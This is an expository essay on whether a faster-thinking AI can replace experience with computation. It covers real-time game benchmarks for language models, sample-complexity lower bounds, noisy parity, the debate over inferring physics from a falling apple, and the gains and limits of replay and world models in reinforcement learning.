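Suppose a game runs at 60 frames a second and a model needs one second per decision. As in one of the simple worst cases that Riemer and colleagues use in their proofs, exactly one action is right and earns a point in each frame, and the default behaviour never earns anything. The right action stays the same from one frame to the next with probability 0.99, so an action that was right one second ago is still right with probability 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.55.

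| Set-up | Actions per second | Age of the view | Subjective thought per decision | Share of possible points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy at ordinary speed | 1 | 1 second | 1 second | 0.9% |
| Sixty staggered copies | 60 | 1 second | 1 second | 55% |
| One copy, 60 times faster | 60 | 1/60 second | 1 second | 99% |
| One copy, 600 times faster | 60 | 1/60 second | 10 seconds | 99% |

Sixty copies of the agent do the same amount of computation per second as one copy on a clock sixty times faster. Both provide an action for every frame, but each action from the sixty copies responds to a view that is a second old. The faster clock removes nearly all of that delay.

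A further tenfold speed-up gives the agent ten subjective seconds to think about each frame, but no more frames to act in, because an hour of play contains 216,000 frames at any thinking speed. In Ramstedt and Pal's model, an action that is ready early takes effect when the next frame arrives, so faster reactions stop helping beyond a speed-up factor of *s* = *d*/*u*, which is 60 here. The extra thought doesn't help in this game, since the right action is obvious to anyone who knows the current state. In a game with more depth, the agent might find a better move in ten seconds than in one, and if it had nothing left to decide, it could use the time to plan or go over old experience.

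Up to that point, the faster clock also speeds up learning. At ordinary speed, a single copy sees the results of 3,600 of its own choices per hour. At sixty times the speed, it sees 216,000. The environment supplies frames at the same rate as before, but many more of them show the results of the agent's own choices. If learning depends on the number of such results, it could become up to sixty times faster. Beyond a factor of 60, the agent, like the soufflé cook, has to wait, in this case for the game.

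The limit comes sooner if the environment is slow to respond. If a game takes 17 frames to react to each button press, as Pokémon Blue sometimes does, a model that needs one second per decision only has to become about 3.5 times faster to act as often as the game can respond.

### Language models against a running clock

Language models that reason before they act are especially slow, and recent tests show how much this hurts their performance. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games in which the model crosses a busy road, plays Snake, or cooks with a partner. Each game advances by one step whenever the model has generated a fixed number of tokens, and a default action applies if the model hasn't finished. Counting tokens instead of seconds makes the results independent of the hardware. Raising the allowance from 4,000 to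 32,000 tokens per step is equivalent to making the model eight times faster. For an agent that planned at length, this raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.92 out of 1.

An agent that kept its answers short did equally well at every pace, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. Cutting off long reasoning at the deadline didn't help, because the model usually hadn't reached a useful action by then. The most robust design ran two models at once, a slow one that planned and a fast one that chose each action after reading the slow one's unfinished reasoning. It scored 0.58 at the fastest pace and 0.90 at the slowest.

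In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) come closest to measuring the speed-up factor directly. They built 100 small visual games, such as typing a code on a keyboard that keeps rotating, and slowed down every clock in them. For the agent, running a game 64 times slower is nearly the same as thinking 64 times faster. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% when they ran 4 times slower, 48% at 16 times slower and 57% at 64 times slower. It solved 75% when the games paused during each decision.

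Most of the improvement came as the speedup rose from 4 to 16 times, but even a 64-fold speedup did not match the score with the games paused. Agents like this often spend more than ten seconds on an action, which is still about a sixth of a second of game time at 64 times the speed. Even unlimited speed would have left a quarter of the games unsolved. A higher reasoning setting raised the score by 17 percentage points when the games paused, but by only one point when they ran at normal speed. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, solved 9 out of 20 at normal speed.

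When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, it solved 31% of the games at normal speed. It wrote small programs that watched the screen and acted between the model's responses. On the rotating keyboard, one of these programs found the keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. An agent can get some of the benefit of a faster clock by handing quick reactions to a simple program, if it can work out in advance what the program should do.

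Another option is to use a faster model, though faster models usually have worse judgement. In Pan and colleagues' 180 game tasks, the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, and Jev, a model that picks from a list of allowed actions, took about half a second. When the games paused while the models thought, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six types of game. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.5 out of 100 on average and Jev scored 13.5. No model scored above 17, and some that answered in less than half a second scored below 5.

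*StreamDecisionBench* (2026) found the same conflict between speed and accuracy in decisions about a changing stream of text. Leaving out the reasoning step made the model Terra 0.77 seconds faster and raised its overall score. Luna became 1.13 seconds faster but lost so much accuracy that its score fell. The best balance depends on the task. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, adjusted the balance separately for a fighting game and for simulated trading, and improved the win rate by up to 80% and the daily yield by up to 26.5%.

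In conversation, a model can reply sooner by starting to think while the other person is still talking. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports that this shortened the wait for a spoken reply by 19% on average. It works only if the model finishes thinking before the speaker finishes the sentence. In a set of mathematics problems, a small, fast model managed this for 88% of the problems and a slower one for 52%.

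Pan and colleagues also found a use for the slow model between games. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried other actions in paused copies of the games, and wrote instructions, which Jev then tested at full speed. After two rounds of this, Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, although GPT-6.1-sol took no part in the games themselves. Trying things out seems to have been essential. In a comparison after one round, the score was 13.1 with instructions that GPT-6.1-sol wrote from the failures alone, and 19.4 with instructions that the two models had also tried out. GPT-6.1-sol had plenty of time to think in both cases, but it needed new experience to give useful advice. It could get that experience only because the researchers could save a game and return to the same moment, which is often impossible in the physical world.

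## How much experience a task requires at the least

A fast thinker can work out the billionth digit of π without looking at anything, because the definition of π determines it. Other facts can't be computed. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of someone who mentions having three siblings, the first male and the second female. No mind, however powerful, can tell from that statement alone whether the third is male or female.

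If two possible worlds would have given a learner exactly the same observations, the learner reaches the same conclusion in both, however long it thinks. If the right answer differs between the worlds, the learner is wrong in one of them. Only an observation that would come out differently in the two worlds can help. Often the worlds differ only in how frequently something happens, and then one observation gives little evidence about which world is the real one. The number of samples that a task requires for a stated accuracy and confidence is its sample complexity. A proof that no learner can succeed with fewer than a certain number is a lower bound, and it gives a figure for *n*<sub>min</sub>, the number of trials needed even with unlimited thought.

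### Telling 50% from 55%

Suppose the cabinetmaker's apprentice wants to know whether a new glue is better than the old one. Joints made with the old glue survive a drop test half the time, and joints made with the new glue survive either half the time or 55% of the time. The workshop has one clamp and the glue sets overnight, so the apprentice can test only one joint a day. This is the same problem as telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 55% of the time.

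After *n* tests, the apprentice should expect 0.5*n* survivors in one case and 0.55*n* in the other, a difference of 0.05*n*. The actual count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.5√*n*. After 100 tests, the difference and the standard deviation are both 5, so luck can easily hide the difference. After 1,080 tests, the expected counts are 540 and 594, and the standard deviation is a little over 16. If the apprentice draws the line halfway, at 567, the answer is wrong only when the count strays at least 27, or about 1.645 standard deviations, toward the other expected count, which happens 5% of the time in either case. *Sample sizes required*, in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, derives the general formula with the same approximation. At one test a day, 1,080 tests take about three years.

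More thought doesn't shorten the testing. If the tests are independent, the number of survivors contains all the information the results give about the glue. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, shows that no other analysis of the same results can lower one error rate without raising the other. A mind a thousand times faster could save at most the few seconds a day that counting takes.

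The apprentice can save time by stopping as soon as the count is lopsided enough. The best such stopping rule needs about 530 tests on average, or a year and a half, and Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no rule with the same error rates needs fewer on average. Ten clamps would also save time, but only by supplying ten times as much experience per day. Smaller differences take much longer to detect, because the number of tests grows with the inverse square of the difference. Telling 50% from 52.5% takes about 4,300 tests, or twelve years.

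### A lower bound for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning task can contain a great many such coins, one for each action in each state. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, gave a lower bound for such tasks, which they published in a longer version in 2013. For small enough ε and δ, any learning algorithm needs at least

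*T* = *N* / (8100 ε² (1 − γ)³) × ln(*N* / (72δ))

observations. The symbols mean the following.

- *T* is the number of observed transitions. In each one, the learner tries an action in some state and sees which state comes next.
- *N* is the number of state–action pairs, which is the number of states times the number of actions if every state offers the same actions.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward *t* steps ahead counts γ<sup>*t*</sup> times as much as one now, so about 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. For γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps.
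- ε is the largest error allowed in the learner's estimate of an action's value, meaning the total discounted reward that the action leads to if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. Each step pays between 0 and 1.
- δ is the allowed probability that some estimate misses this accuracy.

The cube comes from the tasks used in the proof. Each action leads to its own state, which gives one point per step. At every step, the agent stays there with probability *p* and otherwise moves permanently to a state that gives nothing. If *h* = 1/(1 − γ) and the chance of leaving is about 1/*h*, a small change in *p* changes the expected total by about *h*² times as much, so the learner has to know *p* to within about ε/*h*². The variance of one observation is about 1/*h*. As with the glue, the number of observations needed is roughly the variance divided by the square of the precision, which gives (1/*h*)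 / (ε/*h*²)² = *h*³/ε². With *N* coins to measure, the total is *N* times as large, apart from the logarithm.

Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the requirement, and looking ten times further ahead multiplies it by a thousand. The formula has no term for computing speed, because it applies even to a learner with unlimited time to think. The formula is a poor guide to how many days a task will take. Azar and colleagues also proved that a simple method, which counts transitions and then plans with the estimated probabilities, succeeds with a number of samples given by a formula of the same form. But the constant in that formula is 68, compared with 1/8100 in the lower bound, so the two differ by a factor of more than half a million.

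The bound also describes the worst case. The learner starts without knowing the transition probabilities, and the tasks are among the hardest of their size, so a particular task may need far less experience. The assumptions do give the learner one advantage, because it can try any action in any state at any time, whereas a robot first has to reach that state.

*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) points out gaps in the original proof. The proof treats each state–action pair as a separate coin and assumes that tossing one reveals nothing about the others. In the tasks as written, however, all the coins have the same bias, so tossing one reveals something about the rest. Zurek and Chen constructed new tasks in which one unknown action is slightly better than all the others. They proved a bound of the same form for finding a good policy if the learner decides in advance how often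 to sample each pair. For learners that choose as they go, they cite a bound from 2020 that has ln(1/δ) in place of the logarithm containing *N*. So for finding a good policy, the dependence on *N*, ε and γ holds, and only the logarithm is in doubt.

### When the data suffice but the computing doesn't

A learner can have enough data to identify the answer and still have no practical way of finding it. Suppose a panel has 100 switches and a lamp. The lamp lights up when an odd number of the switches in a hidden set are on, except that it does the opposite one time in ten. There are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible sets. Seeing how the lamp responds to a few hundred random settings of the switches is enough to single out the right set, because it predicts the lamp correctly 90% of the time and every other set does so only about half the time. But a machine that checked a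 million billion sets a second would need about 40 million years to check them all. Making it a thousand times faster would cut this to 40,000 years, but adding ten more switches would bring it back to about 40 million.

Computer scientists call this problem learning noisy parity. Some methods are faster than checking every set, but even the best known one takes time that grows almost exponentially with the number of switches. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) builds reinforcement learning tasks around this problem. The number of samples needed in these tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, but if noisy parity is as hard as it seems, the computing time grows nearly as fast as some power of the number of hypotheses.

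A computational-statistical gap exists when a learner has enough data to solve a task but cannot compute the solution in reasonable time. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane and Lovett, 2022) found the first such gap for reinforcement learning tasks in which the value of each action is a weighted sum of known features. A modest number of samples is enough for these tasks, but no algorithm can solve them all in time that grows only polynomially with their size, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few computer scientists believe. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) showed under a stronger assumption that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of features and the length of the task.

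A faster clock can reduce the number of trials a learner needs, down to *n*<sub>min</sub> but no lower, by letting it use a method that takes more computing. The algorithm in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) needs a number of samples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, but it has to go through the candidates one by one, which is far too slow in practice. With a thousand times as many candidates, it needs only a few times as many samples but a thousand times as much computing. A learner whose clock is too slow for this has to use a cruder method that needs more experience. In the glue example, the apprentice is at the minimum from the first day, because the best method is to count. Later sections cover how close practical methods come to the minimum on harder tasks.

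### Choosing the question

A learner can also lower the minimum experience a task requires by choosing what to observe. Suppose the apprentice wants to find the pressure at which a clamp begins to crack a certain kind of board, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Every board cracks above that pressure and none cracks below it. The apprentice tries 500 first. If the board cracks, the apprentice tries 250 next; if not, 750. Each test halves the range that could contain the answer, and since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, ten tests narrow it to less than one unit. If someone else picked the pressures at random, the apprentice would need roughly a thousand tests before the nearest ones on either side came within about a unit of the answer. At one test a day, choosing the pressures reduces the work from nearly three years to ten days.

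No strategy can do much better than ten. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Each pressure test reaches this limit because its two possible results are equally likely beforehand and each rules out half the range. The glue test also has two possible results, but each has nearly the same probability whether the new glue is better or equally good. If the apprentice initially considers these two possibilities equally likely, the first result provides only about 0.002 bits of information about which is true.

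The saving also depends on how reliable the tests are. If 10% of tests give the wrong result, finding the pressure takes at least 19 tests on average. If 45% do, it takes about 1,400, even with the best choice of tests. Most experiments fall between the clamp and the glue.

Choosing the next test takes almost no thought when the learner only has to halve a range. But if the strength of a joint depends on the wood, glue, temperature and cut together, finding the most informative test can take a lot of computing. A faster mind could do that computing between results and so need fewer tests. The tests would still have to run one after another, because each choice depends on the last result, which limits how much copies of the learner can do in parallel.

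### What the learner already knows

The worst-case bounds apply to a learner that knows nothing about how the task is built, and such knowledge can reduce them greatly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results of this kind. Without such knowledge, a learner needs about *NH*³/ε² trials, ignoring constants and logarithms, where *H* is the number of steps in a trial. If the learner knows that rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of *d* known features, about *d*³*H*⁴/ε² trials are enough. For a ten-step task with ten million state–action pairs and ten features, the second figure is a thousand times smaller.

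A learner may instead know that one of a limited set of policies is good enough. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) shows that the number of samples needed then depends on the set's spanning capacity rather than on the total number of states. Spanning capacity is roughly how many different state–action pairs the set's policies can reach between them. For example, a cook who knows that one of three recipes is good enough only has to compare those three, however many other things could be done in the kitchen.

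People bring a lot of such knowledge to a new task. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues had people play a video game with platforms, ladders and monsters, then disguised the objects so that players couldn't tell what anything was for. Players went from finishing in under two minutes to taking over twenty, and they moved about almost at random. Most of the disguises made little difference to a reinforcement learning agent on a similar game, because it had no prior knowledge of the objects.

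The best-known comparison between people and machines is driving. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train driverless cars on millions or billions of miles. In 2026, AI researchers disagreed about what this shows. One side argued that the comparison leaves out most of the teenager's training. By the first lesson, a teenager has spent about 17 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. The car's hardware also matters, because larger networks need less data to reach the same performance. The computer in many Teslas has room for about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has about 150 trillion synapses.

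Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain learns, replied that earlier experience can't be the whole explanation. If it were, engineers could let a standard learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. This would be much easier than what the companies do now, yet nobody has managed it. Byrnes concludes that the brain can do things no existing algorithm can. He also estimates that well over 99% of the data entering the brain is visual, but people who have been blind from birth are just as capable except where sight matters directly. The amount of sensory data therefore can't explain much.

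His opponent conceded that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but said that a network able to learn like a teenager would be too big for a car's computer. He gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means continuous driving, it is over 17,000 hours, so even this optimistic estimate requires several hundred times as much practice as a teenager gets, unless the teenager's childhood counts as practice.

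The disguised-game experiment partly supports the first side, since it shows that earlier knowledge can make learning at least ten times faster. It can't show whether the brain also has a better algorithm, because the players still knew a lot about space, movement and cause and effect. The driving comparison also doesn't clearly define what counts as having learned to drive. A teenager who has just passed the test is not yet a safe driver, and learning to handle rare emergencies takes many more miles.

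If the difference comes from an algorithm, a machine that had it would need less experience of every kind. If it comes from childhood, somebody has to supply a substitute for childhood, which again saves a faster mind time only if it is recorded or simulated. People also get some knowledge from evolution. In the comments on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, one reader pointed out that the human genome contains less than a gigabyte, so whatever people inherit might be compact enough to build into a machine. The essay's author replied that the complex machinery that turns a genome into a brain may also hold a lot of information.

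### The falling apple

*That Alien Message* describes an extreme case of a fast mind with little data. On an Earth where Einsteins are common, the stars flicker in a code at one bit per second for a month and a half, sending 4.2 million bits. The bits form a picture from another universe, and a second picture arrives ten years later. By the third, people have a fairly good theory of the physics in the pictures. Eventually they persuade the senders to connect them to the senders' internet. They read a few of the senders' physics papers and get a laboratory there to make the parts for tiny machines. Counting from the senders' first attempts at conversation, this takes half a billion years on Earth and three days for the senders, a speed-up factor of about 60 billion.

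Yudkowsky argues that people use evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives simpler ones more weight and updates the weights with each observation. It would need infinite computing power. A summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes the weaker claim that a large team of experts could get as far as Galileo's law of falling bodies from a frame or two.

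*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), an essay by a computational physicist, disputes the stronger claim. Three frames can show that the apple accelerates, but not why. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence that masses don't attract each other, because the pull between them is far too weak for a webcam to show. Scientists found the evidence for general relativity in the orbit of Mercury and in starlight bending around the sun. The essay also asks readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both were generated by computer programs that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

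Byrnes objected in the comments that Newton's theory and Einstein's both predict the ordinary law of gravity, so observing that law can't favor either. A mind would then prefer whichever it finds simpler, and a superintelligence might find general relativity about as simple as Newton's theory. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that general relativity would be among the hypotheses considered, but it doesn't answer the physicist's main point that the frames can't make it the leading one.

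*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that even if three frames contained enough information, no mind could extract it. According to the essay, a learner with limited time can infer much less than the data would allow in principle. Inferences have to be built step by step out of ideas the learner already has, just as nobody learns to raise numbers to powers before learning to multiply. A mind therefore has a very long way to go unless it starts with the right ideas, which it must have got from somewhere. The essay concludes that training an AI will always take a lot of data and time.

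The argument about steps is sound, but steps of thought take subjective time, so a faster mind can push this limit back. More steps also don't necessarily require more data. One commenter brought up AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. The author replied that millions of games are a lot of processing, which is true, but AlphaZero computed all of them from the rules and needed none from outside.

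The two sides are closer than they seem, because Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can infer. He would also bet that not even a superintelligence will come close to using its senses efficiently. His own story shows that thought can't always replace new data. The best minds on Earth spend ten years studying the first picture and are left with two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, are enough to choose between them.

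## Learning more from the same experience

We assumed that the soufflé cook could learn as much from 20 soufflés as from 100 by thinking for a subjective week after each one. Researchers who train game-playing programs, robots and language models have measured such savings, because computing is often easier for them to get than experience. The savings are large at first but shrink as more computing is added. They also depend heavily on the method, and some obvious ways of studying harder make the learner worse.

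### Replay

A learner can keep a record of what happened and train on it again. Suppose a robot starts at one end of a corridor of 100 squares, with a reward on the last one. It estimates each square's value, meaning the reward it can expect from there on, and every estimate starts at zero. After each step, it sets the estimate for the square it left to the reward it received plus the slightly discounted estimate for the square it reached. On the first trip, only the estimate for the square next to the reward rises, because every other step led to a square whose estimate was still zero. On the second trip, the estimate for the square before that rises too. The robot therefore needs about a hundred trips before its estimate for the starting square rises above zero. If it has a record of the first trip, it can get every value right without walking again by replaying the steps once from last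 to first.

Long-Ji Lin described this technique, experience replay, in 1992. It became standard after DeepMind used it in DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of Atari console games from the picture on the screen. DQN stores each step as a screen, a button press, the points gained and the next screen. For each training update, it draws 32 stored steps at random. It adjusts its network to move the estimated value of each button press closer to the points gained plus the discounted value of the best button on the next screen.

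The update-to-data ratio, or replay ratio, is the number of training updates per step of new experience. DQN makes one update for every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, and uses each stored step about eight times on average. A learner with a faster computer can raise the ratio without collecting more experience.

### Practising inside a learned model

Replay repeats only what the learner did. A learner with a world model, a learned predictor of the environment, can also practise what it might have done. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is the simplest version of this approach. After each real step, Dyna runs the following routine.

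1. It updates its value estimates from what just happened.
2. It notes in its model which state and reward followed the action.
3. It picks a state and action it has tried before, asks the model what would follow, and updates its estimates as if this had really happened.
4. It repeats the third step a fixed number of times before acting again.

In a small maze from the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, a learner with no imagined steps needed about 25 trials to find a nearly optimal route. With 5 imagined steps per real step, it needed about 5 trials, and with 50, it needed 3. The first trial took about 1,700 steps in every case, because the learner had nothing useful to rehearse until it reached the goal.

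Dyna's model of this maze is little more than a table of past events. Newer systems use neural networks, which can also predict the results of actions the agent has never tried. In the Dreamer family of agents, a network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to predict the next list and the reward. The agent then uses the model to simulate a few steps from remembered moments, and improves its policy on these imagined trials. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes this as a division of labour, in which real interaction serves only to form the model and the trial and error requires no real interaction.

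EfficientZero, from 2021, also uses its model to choose each move. It searches through possible sequences of actions, using the model to predict where each would lead, and picks the action with the best search results. It also trains its network to predict the outcome of the search, so the next search starts from better guesses. Such an agent needs computing speed during play as well as between trials.

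### Two hours of Atari

DQN played each game for 200 million frames, or about 38 days at the console's normal speed. The professional games tester whose scores serve as the human standard had about two hours of practice. The Atari 100k benchmark gives agents about the same amount of practice, 100,000 four-frame steps on each of 26 games. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the human tester gets 1, and agents can score above 1.

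*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reported that EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human mean and median within this allowance. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) matched it with BBF, an agent that relies on a larger network and heavy replay instead of planning with a world model. The best recent results include those of *DyMoDreamer* (2025), which uses a world model, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which relies on replay. The last column of the table averages only the middle half of all runs, so a few games with enormous scores don't dominate.

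| Agent | Play per game | Mean | Median | Mean of middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 38 days | 2.20 | 0.959 | – |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 2 hours | 1.904 | 1.160 | – |
| BBF (2023) | 2 hours | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 2 hours | 1.566 | 0.713 | – |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 2 hours | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 |

Within six years, agents thus needed about 500 times less play to reach DQN's level, and scores have risen little since. Chen and colleagues report the highest median in their comparison, but they left out EfficientZero, which had a higher median in 2021. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero's successor, EfficientZero V2, as the best agent at that time. Agents with good average scores also still do worse than the human tester in many games. The agent of Chen and colleagues beats the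 tester in 14 of the 26 games, and BBF beats the tester in 12.

The amount of computing needed for training has also fallen. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, EfficientZero trains for about 8.5 hours per game on four graphics processors and 512 ordinary processor cores. BBF takes 10 hours on half of one A100, a graphics processor common in data centres. IRIS, a world-model agent from 2022 with much lower scores, takes a week on half an A100. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) trained a single model on all the games, with an average score of 1.104, and reports about 3.5 hours of training per game on consumer graphics cards.

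Extra computation explains only part of the 500-fold saving. BBF makes eight updates per step, 32 times as many as DQN, but it takes so few steps that it makes only 800,000 updates in all, against DQN's 12.5 million. Each update takes more computation because BBF's network is larger, but much of the gain comes from the network and the training method. A faster computer would not have let DQN learn in two hours, because most older methods get worse when the replay ratio rises.

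Heavy replay makes faster computation more valuable. If the games ran at console speed and BBF alternated between playing and training on replayed experience, it would need about 12 hours per game, with less than two spent playing. Instant computation could therefore make it about 6.4 times faster. DQN would still need its 38 days of play, even with instant computation.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) show in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that the benefit of extra computation depends heavily on how an agent uses it. They ran BBF at two updates per step, and it scored 0.84 on the middle-half measure. Making its network about five times larger took 14 times as much computation and lowered the score to 0.72. Using five networks of the original size, each learning towards the average of all five estimates, took 8 times as much computation and raised the score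 to 0.96. With five runs per game, the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but the larger single network clearly didn't help.

Some experience also contains almost nothing to learn from. In Freeway, the player scores only after crossing a busy road, and a random player almost never gets across within the allowance. DreamerV3 and several similar agents score zero. An agent that has never crossed the road can't use replay or a world model to learn the value of crossing it.

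Agents can respond by collecting better experience. They usually explore by pressing a random button now and then. *Counteractive RL* (Korkmaz, 2026) has the agent press the button it currently rates lowest instead. Early in training the ratings are nearly random, so this button is about as good as any other, but its result tends to differ more from what the agent expected, so the agent learns more from it. Korkmaz reports a 248% improvement over the baseline method on Atari 100k with no extra computation. The baseline was older and weaker than BBF, so this doesn't show that BBF would gain as much.

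### Robots that learn without a simulator

A physical robot can't run faster than real time, which makes it a better test of whether computing can replace experience. In the DayDreamer project of 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues put a Dreamer agent on a four-legged robot. The robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator or demonstrations. One process controlled the robot while another kept training on the stored data. Soft Actor-Critic, a method that uses replay but no world model, learned to roll over in the same time but not to stand or walk.

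The world model wasn't essential for walking. In *A Walk in the Park*, published the same year by Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine, a robot of the same type learned to walk in about 20 minutes on several kinds of ground, using a carefully tuned relative of Soft Actor-Critic. The algorithm made 20 updates per real step, 80 times DQN's ratio, and the program had to be efficient enough to make them while the robot was operating. The two robots' learning times aren't directly comparable, because the second robot started on its feet and had a ready-made routine for getting up after a fall.

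Jianlan Luo and colleagues extended this approach to robot arms in 2024. Their system, HIL-SERL, learned to do precise tasks such as assembling electronic parts almost perfectly in one to two and a half hours of real-world practice. The robot needed so little practice partly because a person spent time giving it demonstrations and corrections.

### The measured exchange rate

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured how much experience each additional update saves. They trained agents on simulated robots at different update-to-data ratios and counted the steps of experience needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If σ is the ratio and *D* is the number of steps, their results fit the formula

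*D*(σ) = *D*<sub>min</sub> × (1 + (σ/σ<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−α</sup>).

*D*<sub>min</sub> is the amount of experience the method would still need with unlimited updates. σ<sub>0</sub> is the ratio at which the agent needs twice that amount, and α sets how quickly the excess shrinks as the ratio rises. For Soft Actor-Critic on a standard set of robots, the fitted values are σ<sub>0</sub> = 4.02 and α = 0.69. Ant, a four-legged robot in this set, has a *D*<sub>min</sub> of 270,000 steps. The table applies the formula to Ant and also gives the time a physical robot would need at 20 steps a second.

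| Updates per step | Steps of experience | Time on the robot | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 975,000 | 13.5 hours | 1 million |
| 8 | 438,000 | 6.1 hours | 3.5 million |
| 16 | 374,000 | 5.2 hours | 6 million |
| 1,000 | 276,000 | 3.8 hours | 276 million |
| Unlimited | 270,000 | 3.75 hours | – |

Going from one update per step to eight cuts the experience needed by a factor of 2.2. A further 125-fold increase, to 1,000 updates per step, cuts it by only another factor of 1.6. If a computer can only just manage one update per step while the robot runs, making it a thousand times faster would speed up learning by a factor of about 3.5. Even this estimate is optimistic, because Rybkin and colleagues tested no ratio above 16 on these robots. They also had to choose suitable training settings for each ratio.

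On a second set of robots, with a larger network and a newer algorithm, σ<sub>0</sub> was 0.45 and α was 0.74. With these values, an agent that makes one update per step needs only 1.55 times the minimum experience, so extra updates can reduce the experience it needs by at most about a third. Raising the ratio of updates to steps helps less when the method is already good.

*D*<sub>min</sub> resembles *n*<sub>min</sub>, the number of trials that even unlimited thought can't reduce, but it is a property of the method as well as the task. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, varied the size of the network too and fitted

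*D*(σ, *N*) = *D*<sub>min</sub> + (*a*/σ)<sup>α</sup> + (*b*/*N*)<sup>β</sup>,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *a*, *b*, α and β are constants for the task. Raising the update ratio shrinks only the middle term. If the network is too small, the last term remains, however long the agent studies.

The two kinds of extra computation need different hardware. Updates have to run one after another, because each starts from the network the last one produced, so a higher ratio of updates to experience requires serial speed. A larger network mostly adds work that many processors can share. Fu and colleagues compared agents that used the same amount of computation. Agents that put all the increase into updates needed 26% more experience on average than agents with the best mix of updates and network size, and agents that put it all into size needed 11% more. An operator with many ordinary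 chips can therefore get much of the reduction in experience by enlarging the network, without a faster clock.

Engineers also make the opposite trade when experience is easy to collect. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) runs 1,024 simulated robots at once and makes only two updates per 1,024 new steps. This cut the time to train a humanoid to walk from hours to minutes, although it uses a lot of experience.

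### Why the returns diminish

A learner that trains too much on a small amount of experience starts to learn its chance features. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues gave a simulated four-legged robot 100 steps of experience and trained its network on them 100,000 times before letting it continue normally. The robot failed to learn to run even after hundreds of thousands of further steps. A fresh network learned well from data that a similarly damaged agent had collected, so the later data did not cause the failure. This is close to the worst case for a fast mind, which has a lot of time to form habits before much has happened.

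Nikishin's remedy was to reset part of the network from time to time while keeping the stored experience. BBF does this every 40,000 updates. It replaces its last layers with random values and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values, then learns again from everything it has stored. Relearning takes extra computation, which is acceptable as long as experience is scarcer than computation.

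Long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Chen and colleagues found that a few weights grow far larger than the rest, and that this gets worse as the replay ratio rises. On the games Alien and Amidar, their agent did best at a replay ratio of about four updates per step and could get worse at eight. On BankHeist, where points are rarer, it kept improving up to eight, while on Breakout it did best at a low ratio. An agent would therefore have to find the best ratio for each task.

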